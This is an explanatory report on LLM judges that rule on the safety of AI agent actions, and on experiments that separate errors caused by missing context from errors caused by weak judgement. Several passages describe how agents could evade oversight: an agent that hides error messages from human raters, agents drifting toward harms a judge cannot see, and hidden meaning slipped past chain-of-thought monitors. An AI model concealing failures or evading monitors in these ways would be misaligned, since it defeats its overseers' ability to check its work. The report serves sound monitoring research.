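# Missing information or weak judgement: context-ablation experiments on language models that judge the safety of agent actions

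## What is an action judge, and what does it need to know?

An action judge is a language model that rules on whether an AI agent's action, or a record of its actions, is safe or permitted. Companies that build agents use these judges to review actions that a person would otherwise have to approve, and researchers use them to grade long logs of agent behaviour. Judges make some mistakes because they lack a fact and others because they use poor judgement on the facts they have, and it's impossible to tell which from the wrong verdict alone.

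An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, which may delete files, send email or move money. *AutoSpec* (2026), a paper on safety rules for agents, describes an agent as a model, a set of tools, and a loop in which the model picks a tool, the tool runs, and the result goes back to the model for its next choice. An agent differs from a chatbot mostly in how much it can do on its own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, likens the coding agent Claude Code to a simple chatbot when it only plans, but with automatic approval it can take many steps with different tools before any user agrees to them.

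### Before the action, or afterwards on the record

A judge can rule before an action runs. *ToolSafe* (2026) puts that task into one line:

$$y_t = f(a_t,\ H_t,\ u,\ T)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the agent proposes at step $t$, $H_t$ is the list of earlier actions with their results, $u$ is the user's request, $T$ is the description of the tools (if there is one), and $y_t$ is the verdict. The judge's view is everything inside the brackets, which is all the information it receives about a case before giving its verdict. The view doesn't include the result of $a_t$ because the action has not run yet.

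In *AgentTrust* (2026), for example, the judge's prompt is a template with fields for the type of action, the tool, a description, the raw content, the parameters and context. The judge returns one of four verdicts (allow, warn, block or review) along with ratings, including one for how hard the action would be to reverse, from "easy" to "impossible". To rate a deletion on that scale, the judge would need to know whether a copy exists. The template can hold that fact, but someone has to supply it. Judges of this kind are already in wide use, including the classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

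Other judges rule after the agent has acted. Yuan, He and colleagues (2024), in *R-Judge*, collected 162 records of agents at work and had language models mark each one safe or unsafe. Each record consists of a user's instruction followed by rounds of thought, action and feedback from the environment. From the feedback, a judge may learn that a command wiped 4,000 files, but too late to prevent the loss. A judge ruling beforehand can only guess at such an outcome. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, let the judge see some of a command's effects before it rules. Their system runs the command in a sealed-off workspace, shows the judge what changed, and restores the old state if the judge says no.

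A judge that sees every step an agent took may still lack relevant information. The prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) includes the full trace of the agent's steps but limits the additional context to 8,000 characters, so the judge would not see a rule that appeared after that point.

### One command, eight situations

Suppose an office server is short of disk space, and a user has a coding agent clear some. The agent requests permission to run `rm -rf /srv/reports-2023`, which deletes that folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. Suppose also that the deletion is safe only if a backup exists, the user asked for this folder to be deleted, and no retention rule requires the firm to keep the originals. These three yes-or-no facts can combine in eight ways, and the command is safe in only one of them, even though its text is the same in all eight.

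The backup is part of the environment state, which consists of the facts about the system the agent acts on, such as who owns the folder. Wu and colleagues give an example from programming. The command `make clean && make` normally removes built files and recompiles a project. In one workspace it deletes only the build folder, but in another it deletes the source code and its entire version history, because each workspace has a file that defines "clean" differently, and the command doesn't show what that file contains. A judge that sees only the command gets the same input in both cases.

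Intent information is what the user asked for, authorised or meant, and for what purpose. An instruction to "free up some space" leaves it unclear whether the user wants reports-2023 deleted, unlike "Delete reports-2023". *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which describes a layered defence for agents, gives a case where the judge has to rely on intent alone. A user tells the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file contains an account number that the agent has never seen. Paying an unfamiliar account looks like theft, but it may be what the user wanted. The judge receives the user's prompt, the proposed call, the origin of each value in the call, a few earlier calls, and excerpts from any untrusted text that supplied a value. The earlier calls and the excerpts matter because an attacker could have put a different account number in the file.

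Norm information is the set of rules, policy or safety definition that the judge must apply. The retention rule is an obvious example. The assumption above that all three facts must be favourable is a less obvious one, and real judges do not share it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a judge inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex that approves nominally risky actions if the user explicitly requests them. The prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* gives user authorization less weight: "User authorization does not waive an independent safety duty." If a folder has no backup and the user plainly wants it gone, the first judge might allow the deletion and the second might block it, and both would be correct by their own rules.

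A judge that sees only the command has to treat all eight situations alike. If it always allows the command, it is wrong in seven of them, and if it always blocks it, it is wrong in the one where the user had the right to make the deletion. The judge's error rate depends on how common each situation is, but even perfect judgement cannot bring it below the error floor, which is the lowest error rate any judge could reach with the same information.

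### Three ways to get the folder wrong

In this case, the user asked to delete the folder, no rule protects it, and there is no backup. The right verdict is to block the deletion, but three judges allow it, each for a different reason.

The first judge sees the request and the command, but nothing about backups. This is an information deficit, meaning that the view lacks a fact any judge would need to rule reliably. The firm's own system administrator, shown only the same few lines, would be guessing too. A good judge might notice the gap and send the case to a person, if "review" is among its options. That would be sound judgement, but the judge still wouldn't know whether a backup exists.

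The second judge has the configuration file for the nightly backup. The file includes all of `/srv`, but one line excludes every folder whose name begins with "reports-". When asked directly whether a backup of this folder exists, the judge wrongly answers yes. This is a capability deficit, because the judge has enough information but cannot draw the right conclusion from it.

The third judge's view states, halfway down a long listing, that reports-2023 has no backup. The judge answers correctly when asked directly whether there is a backup, but when asked for a verdict it allows the deletion, either because it missed the sentence or because a trained habit of deferring to explicit requests won out. This is a use failure, meaning that the fact is in the view and the judge could apply it but doesn't. A habit can also cause a use failure in which the judge blocks an action it should allow,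 for example when it blocks a command because it contains `rm -rf`, even though the view states that there is a backup, that the deletion was requested and that no rule forbids it.

Cases close to the last two appear among the GPT-4 errors that Yuan and colleagues read by hand. In one, an agent posted a link on Twitter that let anyone edit a document, when it should have allowed only comments. The record included the setting, but GPT-4 did not infer the consequences, which looks like a capability deficit. In another, a user reproduced a long blog post without permission. GPT-4 missed the post's copyright declaration, which the researchers attribute to distraction in a long text. They classify both errors as failure to simulate the scenario, but separating them is more useful for deciding how to fix them. Reading transcripts can only suggest which is which, and nobody reports having asked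 GPT-4 the direct question.

It can also be unclear whether to attribute an error to missing information or weak judgement. For example, a judge's ignorance of what "edit access" permits could count as either. This report treats facts about the particular case as part of the view, and general knowledge of how software and the world work as part of the judge. Other conventions would be defensible, and would classify some errors differently.

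### Counting errors and varying the view

A judge can make two kinds of error, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish them. The false-negative rate is the share of unsafe actions that the judge allows, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe actions that it blocks. On the records of Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4 (the 2023 version, long since surpassed) passed about 38% of the unsafe ones and flagged about 18% of the safe ones. Both rates are needed to evaluate a judge, since one that blocks everything has a false-negative rate of zero but is useless. Missing information can raise either rate. A judge that can't find out about backups may allow deletions or block them all, and changing its instructions can switch it from one to the other without giving it any more information about the backups.

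An experimenter can test whether a missing fact caused an error through context ablation, which means removing or adding one part of the judge's view while keeping the judge and the cases the same. In the folder example, the judge sees the request and the command in one run, and in a second run it also sees the line "no backup of this folder exists". If the verdict changes from allow to block, the judge was able to use the fact, and its absence probably caused the error. Some judges might block the deletion at any mention of backups, so the experimenter would also want to check that the same judge allows it when the line says that a backup exists.

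Yuan and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They gave the models the records a second time with a description of the risk written by human annotators, and GPT-4's F1 score (which combines the share of unsafe records caught with the share of alarms that were right) rose from 72% to 99%. For an unsafe record, the description included the source of the risk, the agent's mistake and the outcome, so the models received the conclusion along with any missing fact. The gain therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4 had lacked information. Six human experts scored 89% from the records alone, so most of the records evidently held enough information for a knowledgeable reader, and much of GPT-4's shortfall must have come from weak judgement.

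### Errors that neither facts nor skill would remove

Sometimes the problem lies in the labels used to score the judge. Suppose the user had said "clear out whatever we don't need" and the agent deleted last year's reports. Two sensible people could label that deletion differently, and the judge would then disagree with one of them whatever it said. ASSEBench, a collection of agent records, gives each record two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) treats a record as ambiguous where those labels differ. Such disagreement arises partly because the labellers lack norm information, so telling them which standard applies removes some of it.

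Some of the disagreement between judge models and human annotators is not due to judge error, though how much is unknown. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), reporting on a joint exercise by government AI institutes in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found that one judge model differed from human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. But the annotators also disagreed among themselves, for instance over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it, and sometimes over whether the same run did any harm. Yuan and colleagues avoided this difficulty by changing or dropping controversial cases, which made their scores cleaner but the judges' task easier.

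Some actions never reach a judge. OpenAI's Auto-review reviews only actions that would cross the boundary of a sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent may work freely. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went ahead without review. The judge reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. They note that the proportions vary with the set-up. If reports-2023 lay inside the area where the agent may write, the deletion could run without review, and a false-negative rate computed on reviewed actions would not include it.

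### Why the cause matters

Missing information and weak judgement need different remedies, and the wrong one can be expensive and change nothing. A judge that lacks information needs access to the facts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a fix: the judge now receives the current status of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and learns whether the destination is public or private before code is sent out. A stronger model alone would still have lacked this information.

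The natural remedy for a capability deficit is a stronger judge, such as one that can work through the exclusion line in the backup file. Trębacz and colleagues say that more powerful models in their tests were better at detecting risk and understanding what the user intended, though they give no figures.

A use failure calls for different prompting or training, since the model already has the facts and the ability it needs. When Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 write an analysis of each round in a record before ruling on the whole, the share of unsafe records it passed as safe fell from about 38% to about 25%, but false alarms on safe records rose from about 18% to 22%. The model and the information were unchanged, so at least some of the original misses were use failures.

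## How can an error be divided between missing information and weak judgement?

An experimenter can split a judge's error rate by cause by comparing the judge with two hypothetical ones. Both draw the best possible conclusion from what they see, but one sees only what the real judge sees and the other sees every relevant fact. The difference between their error rates is the error caused by missing information. The real judge's error beyond that of the hypothetical judge with the same view is caused by weak judgement. The method applies to error rates over many cases and can't explain an individual wrong verdict.

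### Three terms that add up to the error rate

Let $J$ be the judge, $V$ its view and $R(J,V)$ its error rate, meaning the share of cases on which its verdict is wrong. Many different cases can produce the same view. Suppose that a share $p(V)$ of the cases behind a given view are unsafe. The best a judge can do is to block when that share is above one half and allow otherwise, and it will still be wrong on the smaller of the two groups. The average over all views is the error floor:

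$$R^*(V) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(p(V),\ 1-p(V))\big]$$

Now let $F$ be the full view, which contains $V$ and every other fact the experimenter could supply. It has a floor of its own, $R^*(F)$. Start with $R(J,V)$, subtract $R^*(V)$ and add it back, then do the same with $R^*(F)$:

$$R(J,V) = R^*(F) + \big[R^*(V) - R^*(F)\big] + \big[R(J,V) - R^*(V)\big]$$

The first term is the unavoidable error, which even a perfect judge would make with every fact in the experimenter's full view. It covers outcomes that depend on chance and cases where the labellers disagree, and its size depends on which facts the experimenter includes in that view. The second term is the information gap, which is how much the missing facts would reduce a perfect judge's error. The third is the judge's own gap, which is how much its error exceeds that of a perfect judge with the same facts. This term includes both capability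 deficits and use failures, and the formula can't separate them.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) divides the shortfall differently, for monitors that read an agent's written reasoning to detect some property of its output. One part comes from the monitor misreading the reasoning. The other, "elicitation error", is the error the monitor would still make in judging the output if it knew exactly what the output was. The paper calls the first part the "information gap", but the monitor has the reasoning in front of it, so both parts belong to the judge's own gap in the formula above. According to the paper, elicitation error is probably the larger part for current models, and it suggests reducing this error with a more capable monitor, more computing time per verdict or better ways of drawing out the judgement. Misreading could dominate,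 however, when agents hide meaning in innocent-looking text.

### The missing backup in numbers

In an invented example, a firm's agents ask to delete 1,000 folders. The requests look alike except for a line about backups, which the judge may or may not see. A backup exists for 700 of the folders, but 2% of those deletions are still harmful, perhaps because the backup is corrupt. The other 300 folders have no backup, and 95% of those deletions are harmful. The other 5% are harmless because nobody needed the files.

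That makes 299 harmful deletions, 14 in the first group and 285 in the second. A perfect judge that can't see the backup line does best by allowing everything, and is wrong 299 times, or about 30%. If it can see the line, it allows the 700 deletions in the first group and blocks the 300 in the second. It is wrong on the 14 harmful deletions it allowed and the 15 harmless ones it blocked, or about 3%.

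Suppose the firm tests two real judges on these requests. The small one gets 36% of them wrong without the backup line and 15% wrong with it. The large one gets 31% wrong without the line and 5% wrong with it.

| Judge and view | Error rate | Unavoidable error | Information gap | Judge's own gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, without the line | 36% | 3 points | 27 points | 6 points |
| Small, with the line | 15% | 3 points | 0 points | 12 points |
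| Large, without the line | 31% | 3 points | 27 points | 1 point |
| Large, with the line | 5% | 3 points | 0 points | 2 points |

Replacing the small judge with the large one gains 5 points without the line and 10 points with it. Without the line, the large judge is already within a point of the floor, so it has almost no room to improve. A firm that compared the two judges only under that condition might wrongly conclude that larger models barely help.

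The small judge's own gap doubles when it gets the missing fact, because it then has to tell safe actions from unsafe ones and often gets this wrong. Without the backup line, the best policy is to allow everything, which takes no skill. The information gap of 27 points therefore overstates what the small judge would gain from the fact. It gains 21 points, because its gap from weak judgement grows by 6. The large judge gains 26.

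### Why extra facts can't hurt the best judge but can hurt a real one

The information gap can never be negative, which follows from a theorem in statistics. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) ranks sources of information by how useful they are for making decisions. If one view can be produced from another by deleting or randomly scrambling parts of it, the best judge does at least as well with the richer view in every decision problem, however serious each kind of mistake is. This is because a judge with the richer view could do the deleting or scrambling itself and then rule as before. The converse is also true, but harder to prove. If one view is at least as good as another for every decision problem, the second must be a scrambled version of the first.

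For problems with two possible states, such as safe and unsafe, Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) expresses the ranking through the two kinds of error. In the backup example, a judge without the line can lower its false-negative rate only by blindly blocking more requests, which raises its false-positive rate by the same amount. Its paired discrimination (the share of faulty cases it flags minus the share of their clean twins it flags) would be zero. The best judge with the line has a false-negative rate of about 5% and a false-positive rate of about 2%, a combination that blind blocking can't achieve.

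Many pairs of views can't be ranked this way. For example, one view may include the backup line but not the user request, while another includes the request but not the backup line. Neither is a scrambled version of the other, so which one gives the lower floor depends on the cases and on how serious each kind of error is.

The proof also assumes a judge that can ignore unhelpful information, and real judges often can't. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with forecasters who estimate the chance that two coin tosses both land heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should answer 25%. Another hears two results, one from this pair and one from an unrelated toss, but believes both are from the pair. This forecaster answers 100% after hearing two heads and 0% otherwise. A common measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the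 average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.1875 and the second 0.25. The second did worse, despite having a useful fact that the first lacked, because it treated an irrelevant result as evidence.

An action judge that blocks deletions at any mention of backups would fail in the same way. With the backup line in its context, it would block all 1,000 requests and be wrong on 701 of them. The floor would fall from 30% to 3%, while the judge's gap above the floor would rise to 67 points.

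### When one error costs more than the other

So far a harmful deletion that slips through has counted the same as a harmless one that the judge blocks. Most firms would mind the first more. If a missed harm costs $c$ times as much as a needless block, the best judge compares $c \cdot p(V)$, the expected cost of allowing, with $1 - p(V)$, the expected cost of blocking, and takes the cheaper option. The floor is then an average cost:

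$$C^*(V) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(c\,p(V),\ 1-p(V))\big]$$

The weights change both the best policy and the floor. The table gives the total weighted error over the 1,000 deletions, with each needless block counted as 1.

| Cost of a missed harm | Lowest cost without the line | Lowest cost with the line | Value of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 (allow all) | 29 | 270 |
| 10 | 701 (block all) | 155 | 546 |
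| 50 | 701 (block all) | 701 (block all) | 0 |

If allowing a harmful deletion is penalized 10 times as heavily as blocking a safe one, a judge without the line about the backup should block every deletion, whereas with equal penalties it should allow them all. At 50 times, even a 2% chance of harm is too high, so the best judge blocks every deletion whether or not there is a backup, and the line becomes useless. An experiment could therefore find that a piece of context makes no difference simply because the judge's instructions make it too cautious for that context to change its verdict.

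This also means that a judge can look unskilled when it is only cautious. Without the backup line, a perfect judge told to treat a missed harm as ten times worse than a needless block will block everything and err on 70% of requests. If the experimenter then weights both errors equally, the judge's own gap comes out at 40 points, even though its judgement is sound. The experimenter must set the weights and tell the judge what they are before interpreting the last term as weak judgement.

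Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, address this confusion between caution and skill in people. They note that when professionals decide similar cases differently, researchers usually attribute the whole difference to preferences, such as how many false alarms a professional would accept for one extra catch. Their framework, which they apply to radiologists, also lets skill vary. It requires cases to be assigned almost at random, so that each professional gets a comparable mix, and even then the data only narrow preference and skill to a range.

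The same logic applies to action judges. If two judges are equally skilled but one is more cautious, the cautious one should block more safe actions and miss fewer unsafe ones. A judge that blocks more safe actions and also misses more unsafe ones must be less skilled or have less information. Experimenters can rule out a difference in information more easily than hospital researchers can, because they can show every judge the same cases with the same information.

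### The mix of cases can move

The floor also depends on which cases the judge is given. If backups existed for 95% of the folders instead of 70%, with everything else unchanged, the floor without the backup line would drop from 30% to about 7%, and the information gap would shrink from 27 points to 4.5. The same missing fact matters much less when it is nearly always favourable. A measured gap therefore applies to one judge's view on one set of cases, and a test set with unusually many harmful deletions will overstate or understate the gap in daily use.

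The judge can also change the mix of missing information and weak judgement. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people who rate an agent's work for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that steers a model towards the behaviour its raters prefer. In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and CUDA, a related software package, and the rater sees only a log of the output. The agent can add a short instruction to its command to discard error messages. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the failure.

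Lang and colleagues model the rater as having a belief about what happened behind each log, and define a run's overestimation error as how much better it looks than it is. If the rater thinks concealment is unlikely enough, training teaches the agent to conceal. They also prove a result for cases where each state of the world always produces the same observation. If training on these ratings favours a policy that is not truly the best over one that is, the favoured policy raises the overestimation error to look better than the best policy, lowers the underestimation error in a way that worsens its performance, or does both. An agent could lower the underestimation error this way by filling the log with needless detail.

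An action judge's information gap may change over time. The decomposition treats the share of folders with backups as fixed, but if a firm trained its agents on the judge's verdicts, the agents could drift towards actions whose harm the judge cannot see. A measurement of the gap made before training would then be too low.

Lang and colleagues also used simulations to test how much of the damage would disappear if the training method accounted for the rater's limited view. The rater was artificial, and they knew its beliefs exactly. In three of four settings, the corrected method found the best policy where the ordinary one had not. In the fourth it failed because the ratings were compatible with more than one set of goals, so better analysis could not have identified the right one. Their method tries to recover a rater's goals, whereas an action judge gives a verdict on an action, but the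 errors divide in a similar way. Better reasoning about the same evidence repairs some of the loss, and repairing the rest requires other evidence.

### The floor is never observed

In the backup example, counting gives the floor because the requests are identical and 299 of them are harmful. Real views are long texts that almost never repeat, so an experimenter can't count how many unsafe cases share each view and can only put bounds on the floor.

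Any judge's error rate with a given view is an upper bound on the floor for that view. The large judge errs on 31% of cases, so at least 5 of the small judge's 36 points of error come from weak judgement. Human experts' error rate can also provide the bound, as it did when Yuan and colleagues gave experts the same agent records as GPT-4. The bound is subject to chance, however. With 200 test cases and a true error rate of 31%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 3 points, more than half the difference between the two judges. An experimenter who tries twenty judges and takes the lowest error rate will tend to set the bound too low.

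Proving that information is missing requires a lower bound on the error, which is much harder to find. If ten different judges can't get their error much below 31%, the view may lack a fact, or the judges may share a weakness. A better judge might notice, for example, that the folder's name matches an entry in the backup schedule. Experimenters can create a known lower bound by building pairs of cases that differ in one deciding fact and leaving that fact out of the view. The two views are then identical but the correct verdicts differ, so any judge will get half of them wrong on average. However, the lower bound is 50% only because the experimenter chose the mix of cases, and it doesn't show how often real cases lack that fact.

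### Which improvement gets the credit

The error rate falls from 36% for the small judge without the backup line to 5% for the large judge with it, a drop of 31 points. The split between the fact in that line and the stronger judge depends on which the firm adds first. If it adds the fact first, the fact removes 21 points and the stronger judge 10. If it upgrades the judge first, the upgrade removes 5 points and the fact 26. Information therefore accounts for 68% of the drop in one order and 84% in the other, and neither order is more correct.

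The difference arises because the two improvements help each other. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, describe the same problem in economics, where the contributions of several inputs often depend on the order in which the analyst removes them. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, which averages each input's contribution over all possible orders:

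$$\text{fact: } \frac{21 + 26}{2} = 23.5 \qquad\qquad \text{stronger judge: } \frac{10 + 5}{2} = 7.5$$

The averages still sum to 31 points, with about 76% attributed to information. Computing them requires the error rate for each of the four combinations. A study that compared only the small judge without the fact and the large judge with it could measure the 31-point difference but couldn't divide it between information and judgement. The work grows quickly with more inputs. With four inputs (environment state, intent information, norm information and judge strength), there are 24 orders to average over and 16 combinations to run.

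Shapley values divide credit fairly, but they are a poor guide to what to do next. A firm that has the small judge without the fact should compare the gains available from that starting point, which are 21 points for supplying the fact and 5 for upgrading the judge. The Shapley value of 23.5 points is an average and doesn't match any change that anyone could make.

Satopää and colleagues applied the same averaging to a large set of real forecasts. The forecasts came from a tournament, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of people estimated the chances of political and economic events. Their model divides a group's inaccuracy into bias (a systematic lean towards estimates that are too high or too low), noise (variation unrelated to the outcome) and a lack of information. Because the three interact, the researchers averaged each one's effect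 over all six orders. They estimate that removing noise would cut the Brier score of ordinary forecasters by about 50%, while removing bias or supplying full information would each cut it by about 25%. A course meant to reduce bias worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

Those figures should not be applied to action judges, and the categories differ too. The forecasters gathered their own evidence, so "information" in this model means the evidence they used. A forecaster who never looked for a relevant news report, or who read it and missed the point, could lack information in this sense even though the report was freely available. An experiment with action judges can separate unavailable information from a failure to find or understand it, because the experimenter decides what the judge sees. The estimates also depend on assumptions about how forecasts vary, including that forecasters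 don't know their own bias and noise. The researchers concede that some of what they call noise could be systematic effects that their model misses.

The distinction between noise and missing information matters for a common way of improving judges, running several and combining their verdicts. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. If action judges behave similarly, a vote among ten runs of the small judge could shrink the part of its gap that comes from inconsistency. The vote could not get below the 30% floor, because all ten runs would lack the same line about the backup.

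## How is an experiment built that varies information and judge strength separately?

To tell how many errors come from missing information and how many from weak judgement, an experimenter needs the error rate of each judge with each view. An experiment that tests all of these combinations is called a factorial design.

### The grid of cases, views and judges

The full design has four steps:

1. Collect cases and label each one with every relevant fact on the table. For the folder deletion, the labeller sees the command, the user's request, the backup status and the retention rule. The label then stays fixed, however little the judge sees.
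2. Prepare eight views of each case, so that environment state, intent information and norm information are each present in half of them and absent from the other half.
3. Pick judges of several sizes from one model family, and give each several reasoning budgets (limits on how much it may write to itself before ruling).
4. Have every judge rule on every case in every view, in a new session each time so that earlier cases can't influence the verdict.

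With 600 cases, four sizes and three budgets, that comes to 57,600 verdicts.

The cases have to be labelled before any context is removed. Otherwise, a labeller who saw only the command would have to guess about the backup, and a judge that guessed the same way would be scored as correct. The cases also stay the same across views, so a change in verdicts between views must come from the view or from chance. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) applies this principle to groups of AI agents, where seeing other agents' answers could change both an agent's answer and a judge's assessment of it. To isolate the effect on the judge, the experiment holds the answer fixed and shows the judge the other answers in only one of two conditions.

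An experimenter can remove information by marking it as missing or by leaving it out. A line that reads "backup status: not available" alerts the judge to a gap and may make it cautious, while omitting the line gives no warning. Either method is defensible if the experimenter uses it consistently. Norm information can't be removed completely, because any request for a verdict implies some standard. In the condition without norm information, the judge still gets a general instruction to decide whether the action is safe.

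Models from one family tend to share training methods and data, so size is a more likely explanation for a difference between them than for a difference between two companies' models. Changing the reasoning budget varies a judge's strength without changing the model, though the effect may be small. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a test of 22 models on moral scenarios, reports only marginal differences when the models could reason at length. Longer reasoning might help more when a judge has to work through a backup configuration.

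*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) is the closest existing example of this design. It tests judges that check AI agents working in simulated hospital records. Six judges, including two pairs of different sizes from the same family, ruled on 193 correct runs, 416 copies with one planted error each, and 60 copies with a harmless edit. The information given to the judges was added in stages: the task and final answer, then the agent's tool calls, then the record system's responses, then the agent's reasoning. This shows what each addition contributes on top of the earlier ones, but not whether the responses would help a judge that hadn't seen the tool calls. The study also had only two sizes per family, didn't vary the reasoning budget, and always showed the judge the task.

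### Changing one fact and nothing else

The two cases in a matched pair for the folder example have the same request, command and retention rule, but only one has a backup, so the correct verdicts differ. An experimenter who tested only the unsafe case could mistake a judge that blocks at any mention of backups for one that understands whether a backup exists.

Good pairs are hard to write. For *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 pairs in which one fact makes the same action safe or unsafe, and had two people independently check 120 of them. Both agreed for 115 pairs that only the intended fact had changed, and for 107 that the unsafe version was really unsafe. Both checkers passed only 105 pairs on all five of the study's criteria.

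The edit that creates an unsafe twin can also introduce a mismatch that reveals the error. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted errors in records from a simulated customer-service desk. In 75 records, the agent refunded the wrong amount but its closing message still gave the right one, because the edit hadn't changed the message. A judge could catch the mismatch without checking what refund the rules allowed. Real agents may not produce this mismatch. When Mohammadi ran one, all 20 of its refund messages stated the amount it had actually refunded.

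Adding a fact also makes the prompt longer, and the extra length alone can change a model's behaviour. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave agents harmful requests either at the start of a session or after 20 earlier turns. When those turns were blank, Llama-3.3-70B's rate of safe behaviour rose from 24% to 57%, while Qwen3-30B's fell from 60% to 50%. These models were agents rather than judges, but judges are language models too and could react the same way.

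To control for the length and form of an added fact, an experimenter can use placebo context, which matches the real fact in both but has no bearing on the verdict. Shuffling facts between cases produces such placebos. For example, a model judging the deletion of the reports-2023 folder might read "a backup of /srv/invoices-2021 exists". Subtracting the placebo's effect from the real fact's effect leaves the part due to the fact's content. The shuffled line has to keep the other folder's name, because changing it to reports-2023 would make the line false instead of irrelevant.

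The experimenter should also present the deciding fact in two ways, as a plain sentence and inside a long log. If a judge gets the case right with the sentence but wrong with the log, it had the information in the log but failed to find or interpret it. An experimenter who used only the log might wrongly conclude that the fact was useless. Stating a fact in a plain sentence also suggests that it matters, so the sentence should appear next to a few equally plain sentences about irrelevant facts.

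A judge may notice a problem and still not act on it. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a record as safe. Nine acknowledged that the agent had reported a value that contradicted the patient's record, so more information would not have corrected those nine verdicts.

### Holding the instructions and the software still

A judge that sees more information often also gets new instructions, such as "check each step". If both change at once, the experimenter can't tell which one mattered. Mohammadi's main comparison had this problem, and a follow-up experiment addressed it by testing each view of the information with each instruction. Ghafouri tried three instructions but ran only eight of the twelve combinations of view and instruction. Ghafouri used a clinical safety checklist only with the fullest view, so the checklist's effect on a judge that sees less is unknown.

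The answer format also has to stay the same. Chen and colleagues measured how much changing one fact shifted a model's response, both when it gave a safety verdict and when it chose its own next action. GLM-4.7-Flash's verdicts shifted by 58.8 percentage points and its choice of action by 1.7 points. An experiment that asked small models for a verdict and large ones for an action therefore couldn't separate the effect of model size from the effect of answer format.

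Judges can also give different verdicts on identical prompts, so a single verdict per case may reflect chance. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* collects 60 answers per scenario by repeating each combination of three wordings and two option orders ten times. Repeats are informative only if the model's output can vary, so *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) keeps each model's default temperature, the setting that controls randomness, instead of setting it to zero.

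Updates to the software that runs a model can also change the results. In Mohammadi's experiment, a judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of planted errors across four kinds. With the same prompt on a newer version of the software, it flagged 20% to 26%. An experimenter who tested one view before an update and another after it could mistake the effect of the update for an effect of information.

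Finally, the experimenter should register a few predictions before looking at the results. Eight views, four sizes and three budgets make 96 cells, which can be paired in 4,560 ways. At the usual 5% threshold, about 228 of those comparisons would look significant even if nothing had any effect. Ghafouri planned a short list of tests and used a stricter threshold for the main ones to account for how many there were. One prediction was that judges would spot missing steps more easily than wrong values, but the results showed the opposite. Without a planned list, a researcher could easily have presented that result as the expected one.

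### When the added context gives away the answer

Added context is meant to supply a fact, but it can also reveal the correct verdict, a problem known as label leakage. The risk descriptions that Yuan and colleagues gave their judges in 2024 had this problem. According to one, the agent turned off security devices and a refrigerator, which "leads to safety risks and food damage". Descriptions of safe records could also leak the verdict, as in one that includes "It is safe that Agent ask user for clarification". Each description also replaced the analysis the judge would otherwise have written, so the experiment changed both the information the judge had and whether it wrote its own analysis.

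With the descriptions, the F1 score of Vicuna-13B (a small open model from 2023) rose from about 10% to 87%, while the 7B version's rose only from about 6% to 16%. The judges had to answer 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe, then answer again with the digits swapped, and the researchers counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Even with the descriptions, the 7B model was consistent only 49% of the time, compared with 89% for the 13B model. Much of the larger model's apparent advantage in using the information may therefore have come from printing the right digit more reliably. In a later version of the benchmark, Yuan and colleagues put the descriptions to better use, as a reference for grading the judges' explanations.

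To avoid leakage, the added text should state a fact and let the judge evaluate it. For example, it can say "anyone with the link can edit the document" but not "the agent exposed the document to tampering", which comes close to calling the action unsafe. The experimenter can test for leakage by showing a judge the added text without the action. If the judge can still predict the label, the text reveals too much.

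A plain fact can also fail this test if it always goes with the same label. In the folder example, "no backup exists" always means the deletion is unsafe, so a judge could learn to block whenever it sees that line. The test set should therefore include cases where the missing backup doesn't matter, such as an agent that only copies the folder.

### Larger models also know more

A large judge may recognise the name of a backup program and know that it skips certain files by default. Removing that information from the view would then deprive only the small judge of it. If the large judge then did better than the small one, the experimenter might conclude that stronger reasoning makes up for missing information, even though the large judge already had the information.

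Facts about a particular case are easy to control because the experimenter can set them at random. If a coin toss decides which folders have backups, no judge can have learned the answer in training. To control for general knowledge, the experimenter can invent a backup program, or use one that appeared after all the judges' training data ended, and write a short manual for it. Each judge then rules with and without the manual. If the small judge does as well as the large one once both have the manual, the original gap was probably due to knowledge. If it still does worse, the large judge is better at applying what it reads.

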